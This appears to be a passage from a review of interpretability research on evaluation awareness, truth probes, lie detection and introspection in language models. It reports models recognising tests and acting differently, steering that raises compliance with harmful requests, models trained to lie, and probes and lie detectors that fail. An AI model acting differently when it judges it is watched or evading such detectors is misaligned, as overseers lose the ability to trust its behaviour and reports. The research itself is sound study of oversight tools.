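This reply is weak, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 contains almost every possible correlation. The notices Noël prints for the three pairs in the table are more persuasive, because they look like something another researcher might have written. The usual method also gives no rule for choosing among such notices. Noël accepts that the size of the wording effect depends on this set of notices. Asking many researchers to write their own would give a fairer sample.

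The notices are also unrepresentative because all three ordinary-use notices in the table state that nobody is grading or reviewing the exchange, which real users hardly ever write. These directions may therefore reflect the difference between a statement that someone is watching and a denial of it, although a model in ordinary use receives neither.

Noël also attributes the opposite trends in the two scaling studies to wording, which is doubtful because both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 questions that Nguyen and colleagues wrote. The results probably differ because the studies tested different models, or because of details such as formatting. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing only the template around the prompt considerably changed the score of one 20-billion-parameter model.

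When Noël reanalysed both studies, Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer, though Noël didn't have the data to run the check with meaningless directions. Manek had reported that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Noël found that resampling the test prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%, so Manek's method can't locate it precisely enough to show a shift.

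Rewording can also help test explanations. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, and suggested that the models might have seen benchmark questions in training. If so, small Qwen models should score unusually high whichever notices are used. In Noël's experiment, the small models outscored the large ones with half of the 36 pairs. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it makes high scores from one wording poor evidence for it.

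Most of Noël's figures come from four small models, and the largest model in any of the experiments has 32 billion parameters. The conclusions are also about the measurement method, so a model might recognise tests very well even though this score reveals almost nothing about that ability.

### Recognition that models don't mention

A model's own remarks are another measure of evaluation awareness, one that agrees poorly with the directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* looked for such remarks in 3,000 answers from each of six models to prompts from an honesty benchmark. Another language model rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers received 0. Across prompts, the correlation between this rating and the position along the direction was below 0.19 at every layer.

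The correlation is weak partly because nearly all the ratings are 0, so even a perfect direction couldn't correlate strongly with them. If each answer counts separately, the highest possible rank correlation is about 0.41 for the model with the most remarks and 0.07 for the model with the fewest. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the real direction. The real direction evidently doesn't predict when a model will mention a test. It might still detect recognition that the model doesn't mention, but we can't confirm that from its remarks. Partly for this reason, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark the tests it recognises.

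Steering towards testing did produce more remarks, raising the average rating by about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model and by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. But the direction came from prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so adding it may simply put the idea of an evaluator into the model's text, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to represent tests.

The study also followed two Olmo models through training. The direction already separated tests from real conversations before the models had learned to follow instructions. The first round of instruction training changed the direction noticeably (the before-and-after similarity was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger), but later training barely changed it (similarities were at least 0.998). These comparisons all used one set of contrast prompts, and a direction can be extremely stable for one wording, as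 with Noël's 0.9995, but still change a great deal with another.

### From format towards context

Models may rank differently under different wordings because they rely on different clues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to decide whether texts came from a test and explain why. A larger model then sorted the explanations by their main reason. The table lists the models roughly from smallest to largest.

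| Model | Format or artificial details | Inferring the purpose | Remembering a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

The title slightly overstates the change, since format and artificial details such as made-up names remain the main reasons even in the largest models. About half of the increase in other reasons comes from memorized benchmarks, which doesn't show understanding of context either. A model's explanation may also differ from what determined its answer.

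Singh and Chaudhary found some support for the explanations with a second method, which estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in the two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, so the larger model used more of the text. They also tried to make the models classify test prompts as real. Steering changed 16–26% of the answers in the four smaller models and about 40% in the two largest. Rewriting the prompts to remove typical signs of a test changed 39–60%, and doing both changed 63–78%.

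If small models detect multiple-choice letters and larger ones also infer the purpose of a question, a contrast that stresses one of these clues will work better for some model sizes than for others. This could explain part of the interaction between model and wording that Noël measured, but not all of it, because Noël's notices were all ordinary prose and the largest of the four main models had only 7 billion parameters.

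### What survives rewording

Training a probe on both tests and real requests in exam and conversational formats can make its direction much less dependent on format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compares two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The first was trained in the usual way, with exam questions as tests and real requests as deployment. The second was also trained on conversational test prompts and on real requests that a language model had rewritten as exam questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

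| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to detect exam format. The second had learned something else, but not necessarily the purpose of the prompts. The conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue benchmark, and a single language model rewrote all the requests, so a probe could do equally well by learning to recognize that benchmark and those rewritten requests.

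In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test the models' own answers. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 open models separated tests from deployment with an AUROC of 0.714. When format no longer revealed the answer, the best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

Nayan and colleagues found that rewording test prompts affected probes much less than models' answers. In one Gemma model, the accuracy of the answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the activations still contain information that separates the two groups of prompts. However, Noël could sort the same dataset by counting words, and a reworded question about an artificial scenario still differs from a real request in many ways besides its purpose.

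The steering results are harder to explain by surface features of the test prompts. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once. Steering towards testing raised the model's compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards deployment lowered it by the same amount. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The direction therefore affects behaviour that matters for safety, although a direction for exam format or fictional scenarios might do the same. A direction can be useful for steering, as in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even if its score can't be used to compare models.

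The ability to recognise tests also persists, at least in the most capable models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, because using the same questions for all lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Which model had written the replies in the real conversations, a nuisance attribute unrelated to testing, explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like those conversations seemed. Every model judged the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

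The wording of the question could reverse a model's answer. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, it classified at most 5% of them as tests, but it classified more than 89% as tests when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, since the tasks came from a benchmark but looked like jobs that someone wanted done. Researchers could build one direction for a text's origin and another for its apparent purpose, then test which changes how a model behaves.

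## Factuality directions in changing conversations

Noël found that rewriting the prompts used to define a direction changed the results. A fixed direction can also give different results when only the conversation changes. In an experiment published in January 2026, a direction that separated true answers from false ones began to score the false ones higher after a few exchanges. Researchers need some idea of what it means for a model to treat a statement as true before they can say whether the model had started treating the false answers as true.

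### Standards for calling something a belief

According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a model has something like beliefs if it internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks, along with other information, to work out what to write. The paper sets four standards, each a matter of degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right about facts the model should know. | It marks "Paris is in France" as true. |
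| Coherence | The marks survive rewording and respect logic. | It then marks "Paris is not in France" as false. |
| Uniformity | One decoding procedure works for every subject. | The direction for truths about cities also works for numbers. |
| Use | The model relies on the marks. | If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, its advice for a rainy day gets worse. |

If a direction points towards truth for one subject and towards falsehood for another, the paper counts this as two decoding procedures, so the direction is not uniform. The paper leaves open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation, because new information can reasonably change them.

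Researchers could also define belief by behaviour alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) tested whether a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, predicts its responses to new prompts, and found this a useful description of highly capable models. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts any change in a model's stated belief or choice of action as a change of belief. This definition is easy to apply, but under it a model that had agreed to give wrong answers as a game would have changed its beliefs.

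### Early truth probes

The first probes for truth failed the standard of coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt two of them on LLaMA 30B, an early open model. The first, from Azaria and Mitchell, is trained on labelled statements such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Probes trained on other subjects classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. When the statements contained a "not", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes took some account of it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

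The second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from Burns and colleagues and needs no labels. It trains a probe p on pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ so that

p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) ≈ 1,

while keeping the two values well apart. On LLaMA, the resulting probes were 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not they were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the equation perfectly.

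More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so a probe for any of these would do well. CCS can't separate them either, because for any property P, the probabilities of "this statement is true and has P" and its negation also add up to 1.

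The argument is stronger for some of these properties than for others. Researchers can confidently label common misconceptions as false, so they can separate truth from popular belief. Separating "true" from "true and checkable" is much harder, because someone has to check a statement to label it.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a person who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares. The standards therefore include use as well as accuracy.

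In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) later tested how truth directions respond to context by putting a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a conclusion such as "The children are wet". The probes' scores for the conclusion generally changed with the premise, but they often changed with irrelevant premises too. Moving the premise's activation along the truth direction also changed the conclusion's score, which is some evidence that the models use the direction when they draw inferences.

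### The opposite-day test

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction through whole conversations. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and went as follows:

1. A language model wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. The researchers removed ambiguous questions. Because "yes" was correct half the time, a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes".
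2. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" already filled in and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer.
3. They trained a logistic probe on 90% of the general questions to predict whether the answer was factually correct.
4. They asked the remaining questions after various conversations and applied the probe without retraining it.

They summarised the results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q before conversion to a probability, then

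margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)],

summed over all the questions. A question whose correct answer scores 3 and whose incorrect answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it subtracts 5. A change that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out, so only a change in their relative position affects the margin.

In the first conversation, a short script, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along in two examples, saying that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. With no conversation beforehand, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers cleanly. The announcement considerably shrank the margin between them, and after the examples the margin was negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way,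 and both reversals also appeared, less cleanly, in Qwen3 14B.

Gemma's own answers also reversed, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues inferred that the direction might represent the answer the model considers appropriate. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so the appropriate answer is normally the true one, and the two could not be distinguished using the original training questions.

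They therefore trained a second probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day script, always labelling the factually correct answer as correct. A direction for the appropriate answer would fail on half the training data. The second probe found a direction that worked in both conditions, so Gemma's activations distinguished the true answer even when the model was about to give the false one.

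*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan et al., 2026) shows how this can happen within a single pass through a model. The researchers computed one direction from true and false statements when Llama-3.1-8B was told to be honest, and another when it was told to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel once the representations of true and false statements had separated, then became perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. This pattern held across 156 differently worded instructions to lie. It suggests that the model first works out the true answer, then converts it into a false one.

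The same rotation appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view, so it isn't specific to truth. Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from lying runs into honest ones. This changed the answers and rotated the direction, while copying the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the two effects have a common cause, but this doesn't show that the rotation produces the lies.

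### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the second probe on two longer conversations. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had. They then asked it general questions and questions on the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

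The direction kept roughly the same margin for general facts but reversed for questions on the topic. Gemma's answers changed similarly, as the accuracy table shows.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
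| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The "correct" answer to a question about qualia is that Gemma has none, but some philosophers would dispute this. The chakras conversation is a better test because the answers to its questions are less disputable.

The results for general facts were stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe worked on general questions in these same conversations. But the choice of layer can't explain the reversal, which was present from about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first became readable, and in most later layers. In the instructed lies that Yang and colleagues studied, by contrast, the two directions agreed before they separated. A model that drifts into a false claim may therefore differ internally from one that follows an order to lie, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

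Topic questions may also have reversed because the model was less sure of their answers from the start. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model would keep a belief if it assumed other claims that it doesn't reject, one at a time. When two beliefs were equally probable, the less stable one usually moved more under repeated challenge. Beliefs about the locations of cities were more stable (0.88) than those about medical uses of drugs (0.71). Even before the conversation, Gemma was less accurate about chakras than about general facts. Replaying a conversation in which the model insists that sound travels through space would show whether a well-established fact can reverse too.

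Several variations show what the reversal depends on:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
- In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed negative.
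- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

Fiction had a much smaller effect than the conversations. When the user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it more. Strange claims in the context are evidently not enough to reverse the direction. But the stories also differed from the conversations in subject and number of exchanges, so a fairer comparison would present the same claims at the same length, once as a story and once as the model's own statements.

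### Steering at different points in a conversation

The main direction comes from a point where the model has already answered, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate probe for steering. It used the token just before the answer to predict whether "yes" was factually correct. With no conversation beforehand, pushing along this probe's direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

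We would expect a direction that carries an estimate of the truth to have a reversed effect here, as in the test that tells a model to give the wrong digit. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly. If it was working out the true answer and then reversing it, a push towards "yes is correct" would produce "no". This explanation is speculative, because it rests on one conversation and Lampinen and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for this experiment.

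### Using truth probes as lie detectors

A lie detector that compares a model's statements with a truth direction would have missed the false claims about chakras, because the direction reversed along with the answers. Rechecking the probe later in a conversation helps only if the questions cover what the conversation is about. *Don't Ask* (2026) rechecked probes of states such as wellbeing at turns 2–10, and the probes still separated instructed extremes. But the factuality direction would have passed a check that used general facts while giving the wrong result on the topic under discussion.

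Detectors also do badly on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and verified their beliefs from their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but they did much worse on these trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

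### Three readings of the reversal

The reversal could mean that Gemma changed its view of chakras, that it was playing a role, or that the direction never represented factuality. The last two could both be true, since the direction might represent what the character Gemma was playing believes.

The scripted argument is the best evidence for role-playing over a change of view. Both sides' arguments remained in the context, yet the scores depended on which side Gemma was taking. A model that weighed the arguments might change its view once or twice, but it would be odd for its view to switch each time the speaker changed. The partial recovery after one critical exchange and the weak effect of fiction also fit role-playing better, and Lampinen and colleagues favour that explanation.

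Another study suggests that playing a role is not enough to reverse a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), models played historical figures such as Darwin and were tested on claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. With a prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity every time, yet a truth probe still placed these claims close to other false ones. The results of the two studies may differ because a conversation in which the model has already defended a claim has a stronger effect than a description of a character, or because their probes measure different properties.

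Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model kept asserting a claim when a user objected, and whether it used the claim in later reasoning. The table gives results for three kinds of training. A shift of 1 would move a claim's probe score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
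|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly much more widely. That row uses a different set of false claims, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, character training and bad medical advice produced similar behaviour with quite different shifts in the probe score, so behavioural tests and probe scores can't replace each other. Running both behavioural tests after the chakras conversation would show how far the reversal extends beyond the model's answers.

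The opposite-day test supports the reading that the direction never meant factuality, but it ruled out only one alternative. In another example, *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then kept the probe fixed while a user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions that the model got wrong both at first and when asked again. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer. That doesn't fit all the results, because the score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when it abandoned a correct one, as a measure of truth would. The pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models, so it is mainly a warning that a probe trained on correctness can end up measuring a mixture of properties.

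Gemma's direction does not meet the standard of uniformity for a single representation of truth under any of the three readings. After the chakras conversation, it pointed towards truth for general facts but away from truth for claims about chakras. Researchers might still get a usable measure from it if they could predict when it reverses.

A new experiment could separate the readings by using facts that the model learns only from the prompt. Suppose a museum's official timetable says it is closed on Mondays, and the model plays a guide who tells visitors it is open on Mondays. In one version the guide knows the timetable and lies, and in the other the guide hasn't seen it and is sincerely mistaken. The table shows which answer should score higher.

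| Guide | If the direction represents the truth | If it represents the guide's belief | If it represents the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | closed | closed | open |
| Sincerely mistaken | closed | open | open |

Retraining on opposite day could not separate truth from a character's belief because opposite day resembles the first row. The second row can separate them if the model hasn't come to accept the guide's claim. Researchers could check this by ending the role-play and asking the model to plan a visit. If the direction had matched the guide's mistaken claim but the plan avoided Monday, the model would have kept the timetable's information while the direction represented the guide's belief. If the plan included Monday, the model's own view might have changed, or it might still be playing the guide. Asking for the plan in several ways, some far removed from the museum conversation,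 would help distinguish these two explanations.

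## Self-reports compared with internal directions

A model's answers about itself are another crude proxy. Anyone without access to a model's activations can still ask it whether it is happy or notices anything odd, but the answers may only imitate how people talk about themselves in the training text. Researchers have therefore compared these answers with internal directions. If the two agree, they may both be measuring the property, but they may also be responding to the same surface cue, or the question may have created the state that the direction detected.

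### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (March 2026), Martorell and Bianchi compared numeric self-ratings with internal directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and concluded that the ratings tracked the model's internal states. By October they had repeated the work on more models, retitled the paper *Don't Ask* and largely reversed their conclusion.

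Each direction comes from two opposed system prompts. For wellbeing, the model answered 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under a prompt for a warm, optimistic tone and once under a prompt for a melancholic one. Both prompts stressed that the model was not acting. The direction is the mean difference between the two sets of answers. The October version also divides each entry by its variance, so that a few highly variable entries don't dominate.

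The models then held ten-turn conversations about everyday topics, with another language model playing the user. After each turn, the researchers took a copy of the conversation and asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. Models often gave the same digit turn after turn, so the researchers used the expected rating,

r = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9),

where P(i) is the probability of answering i. A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 has a rating of 5.3.

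In the March version, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model's self-ratings correlated well with the direction's score for the previous reply. The rank correlations were 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus, compared with −0.11 to 0.17 for random directions.

The October version used 100 conversations with each of eight LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models, and measured the score at several points. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changes when the score changes by one standard deviation, after removing the average trend over the conversation. The last column comes from the original conversation, where nobody asked for a rating.

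| State | Previous reply | Just after the rating question | Start of the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The ratings had almost no relation to the state before the question. Removing the trend explains part of the difference from March, because two quantities that both drift over a conversation will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. It can't explain the whole difference, because the March version also found correlations of 0.26–0.65 within the first turn alone, where the October average was 0.13. The conversations and the probes had also changed.

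### A question that changes the answer

Asking the model to rate its happiness lowered the wellbeing score computed from its activations by 2.8 standard deviations compared with the next reply in the original conversation. Asking how long its last response had been lowered the score by about as much, so the drop depended little on the subject of the question.

Steering at different points gave stronger evidence that the ratings depend on what happens after the question. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, Martorell and Bianchi steered only the reply before the question, which moved the reply's score by 9–16 standard deviations but changed the ratings by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards changed the ratings by 0.5–1.9 points. Steering the whole conversation, including the question, would have shown that the ratings depend on activations along the direction, but not that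 they reflect the model's state before the question.

The ratings were not specific to the named state either. In 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, the rating was more strongly associated with the direction for its own state than with the other three directions, and chance would give 8. In the same LLaMA model, 7 of 20 random directions changed the happiness rating more than the wellbeing direction did.

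Psychologists have a similar problem, since asking people to report an emotion can change their physical response to it. But the weak agreement in these experiments doesn't show which proxy is inaccurate, since the rating might reflect something about the earlier conversation that the wellbeing direction misses. All eight models are also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

### Injecting a concept

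Researchers can create a known internal state instead of measuring an unknown one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector from just before this question until the end of the model's answer.

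A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

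In some failures, the vector still clearly affected the answer. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tried several variations to rule out simpler explanations:

- Injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no".
- When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported detection in 18% of trials. It was evidently not claiming detection just to be able to mention the concept.
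- Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 of 100.
- When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 answers seemed related to the injected concept.

The experiment can confirm that a model detected an injection and named it correctly, but not the rest of the model's description, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive. Lindsey does not address whether models have subjective experience.

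### Whether the injection writes the report

Injecting a vector for bread into a model makes it more likely to say "bread". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an injection can therefore produce an accurate report without the model detecting anything. They call this causal bypassing because the injection affects the report without going through the state the report is supposed to describe.

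Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate introspection:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The influence is internal, and the model did not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
4. The model registers that it has the state, instead of just expressing it.

Causal bypassing can easily appear to satisfy the first two conditions, since changing the injected vector changes the word in the report. Requiring the model to report detection before naming the concept helps with the third. The evidence for the fourth is indirect. There is no obvious reason for a bread vector to produce the word "yes", so an initial "yes" suggests that the model registered something unusual. This argument fails if injections make "yes" more likely for some other reason, as *Feeling the Strength but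 Not the Source* (2025) proposes to explain results from yes/no questions.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues add a stricter condition, that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Some models appeared to introspect by a looser definition but did not meet the stricter condition. For example, a model might infer a high temperature from the strangeness of its own text, but any other reader could do the same.

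### Replications in open models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen detected 4–54% of injections and Llama 4–32%, depending on the layer. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its 30 or 50 trials without one.

Their controls were closer to the original question than Lindsey's, and did show a bias towards "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection made it say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, Qwen answered "yes" to the real question more often than this, so the bias probably explains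 only part of the effect there.

The models were much worse at naming the concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt hardly changed how often Qwen detected it, but made the right word appear much less often at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering then supplies the correct word. On this account, causal bypassing explains the naming but not the detection.

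Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the bias explanation in another way. If injections worked only by pushing activations along a single direction for "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and subtracted their vectors in both orders, which gives two opposite vectors. In Gemma 3 27B, both vectors triggered detection for 23% of pairs. They also traced detection to components that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other components that produce a default "no". Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

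Training can also hide detection, because models learn to deny having inner states. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the model detected nothing. When Macar and colleagues projected out Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections into earlier text even though its middle layers favoured "yes". Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. But injections also changed its answers to confusing questions, sometimes more than they changed its answers about introspection, so it may partly have been responding to uncertainty.

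Prompt wording can change what an intervention does. In a model that processes both images and text, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added a second direction to encourage reports of injected concepts. With one prompt, such reports rose from none to 80% of trials, and the model correctly reported the concept in 39%. With another prompt, the same direction mainly caused false alarms, at a rate of 83%. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the model correctly reported the concept as a thought in only 3% of trials, and in 49% it listed the concept as something seen in the image.

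These experiments are good evidence that some models can detect a disturbance in their own activations, but they don't show that a model's rating of its own happiness measures happiness. An injected vector is out of place in its context, and a mechanism that responds to anything out of place may not respond to ordinary differences between conversations.

### How models describe their own steering vectors

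Researchers have also asked models what their steering vectors mean. Persona vectors, much like the wellbeing direction, are mean-difference directions; they represent character traits and are built from replies to opposing system prompts. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along its "evil" vector produced replies that another language model rated 93 out of 100 for evil. But when asked about itself, the steered model gave partly incoherent answers.

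They therefore taught the model a new word. They trained only the word's input embedding, until using the word in a prompt made the model write as it did when steered. Then they removed the steering and asked the model what the word meant. It mostly described existential dread, with evil as a minor part. It described the word for the "sycophancy" vector as warmth and the one for "hallucination" as mysticism.

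The experimenters checked these descriptions by asking the ordinary model for replies that were dreadful but not evil. These replies lay about as far along the "evil" vector as the steered ones, but their evil rating was only 19. Replies that were evil but not dreadful lay nearly as far along the vector, so its original name is incomplete rather than wrong. The description also depended on the training text, since a word trained on the replies used to build the vector, instead of the steered replies, just meant evil.

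Dread probably entered the vector through the prompts. A model told to be evil may write like a gloomy villain, and the mean difference would then include gloom as well as malice. The model's description was useful because it suggested a meaning that the experimenters had not considered and could test without relying on the description.

### When two proxies share a flaw

In the first checks of the "evil" vector, steering along it produced evil replies, and evil replies scored highly on it. But the replies' villainous style affected both checks, so their agreement couldn't show that the vector also represented dread.

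Two proxies can correlate strongly just because they share a flaw. Suppose a happiness direction's score is A + 2S and a self-rating of happiness is B + 2S, where S is how cheerful the conversation's wording is. If A, B and S are independent and each has a variance of 1, the score and the rating each have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 4. Their correlation is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, even if neither measures happiness. Among conversations with equally cheerful wording, the correlation would be 0.

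The wellbeing direction could have this flaw. Martorell and Bianchi validated it by steering replies and having another model choose which of two replies sounded happier, and by instructing models to respond "in the happiest way possible". The direction did well on both tests, but the system prompts that defined it also included instructions to use a happy tone, so these results show mainly that it tracks happy-sounding text.

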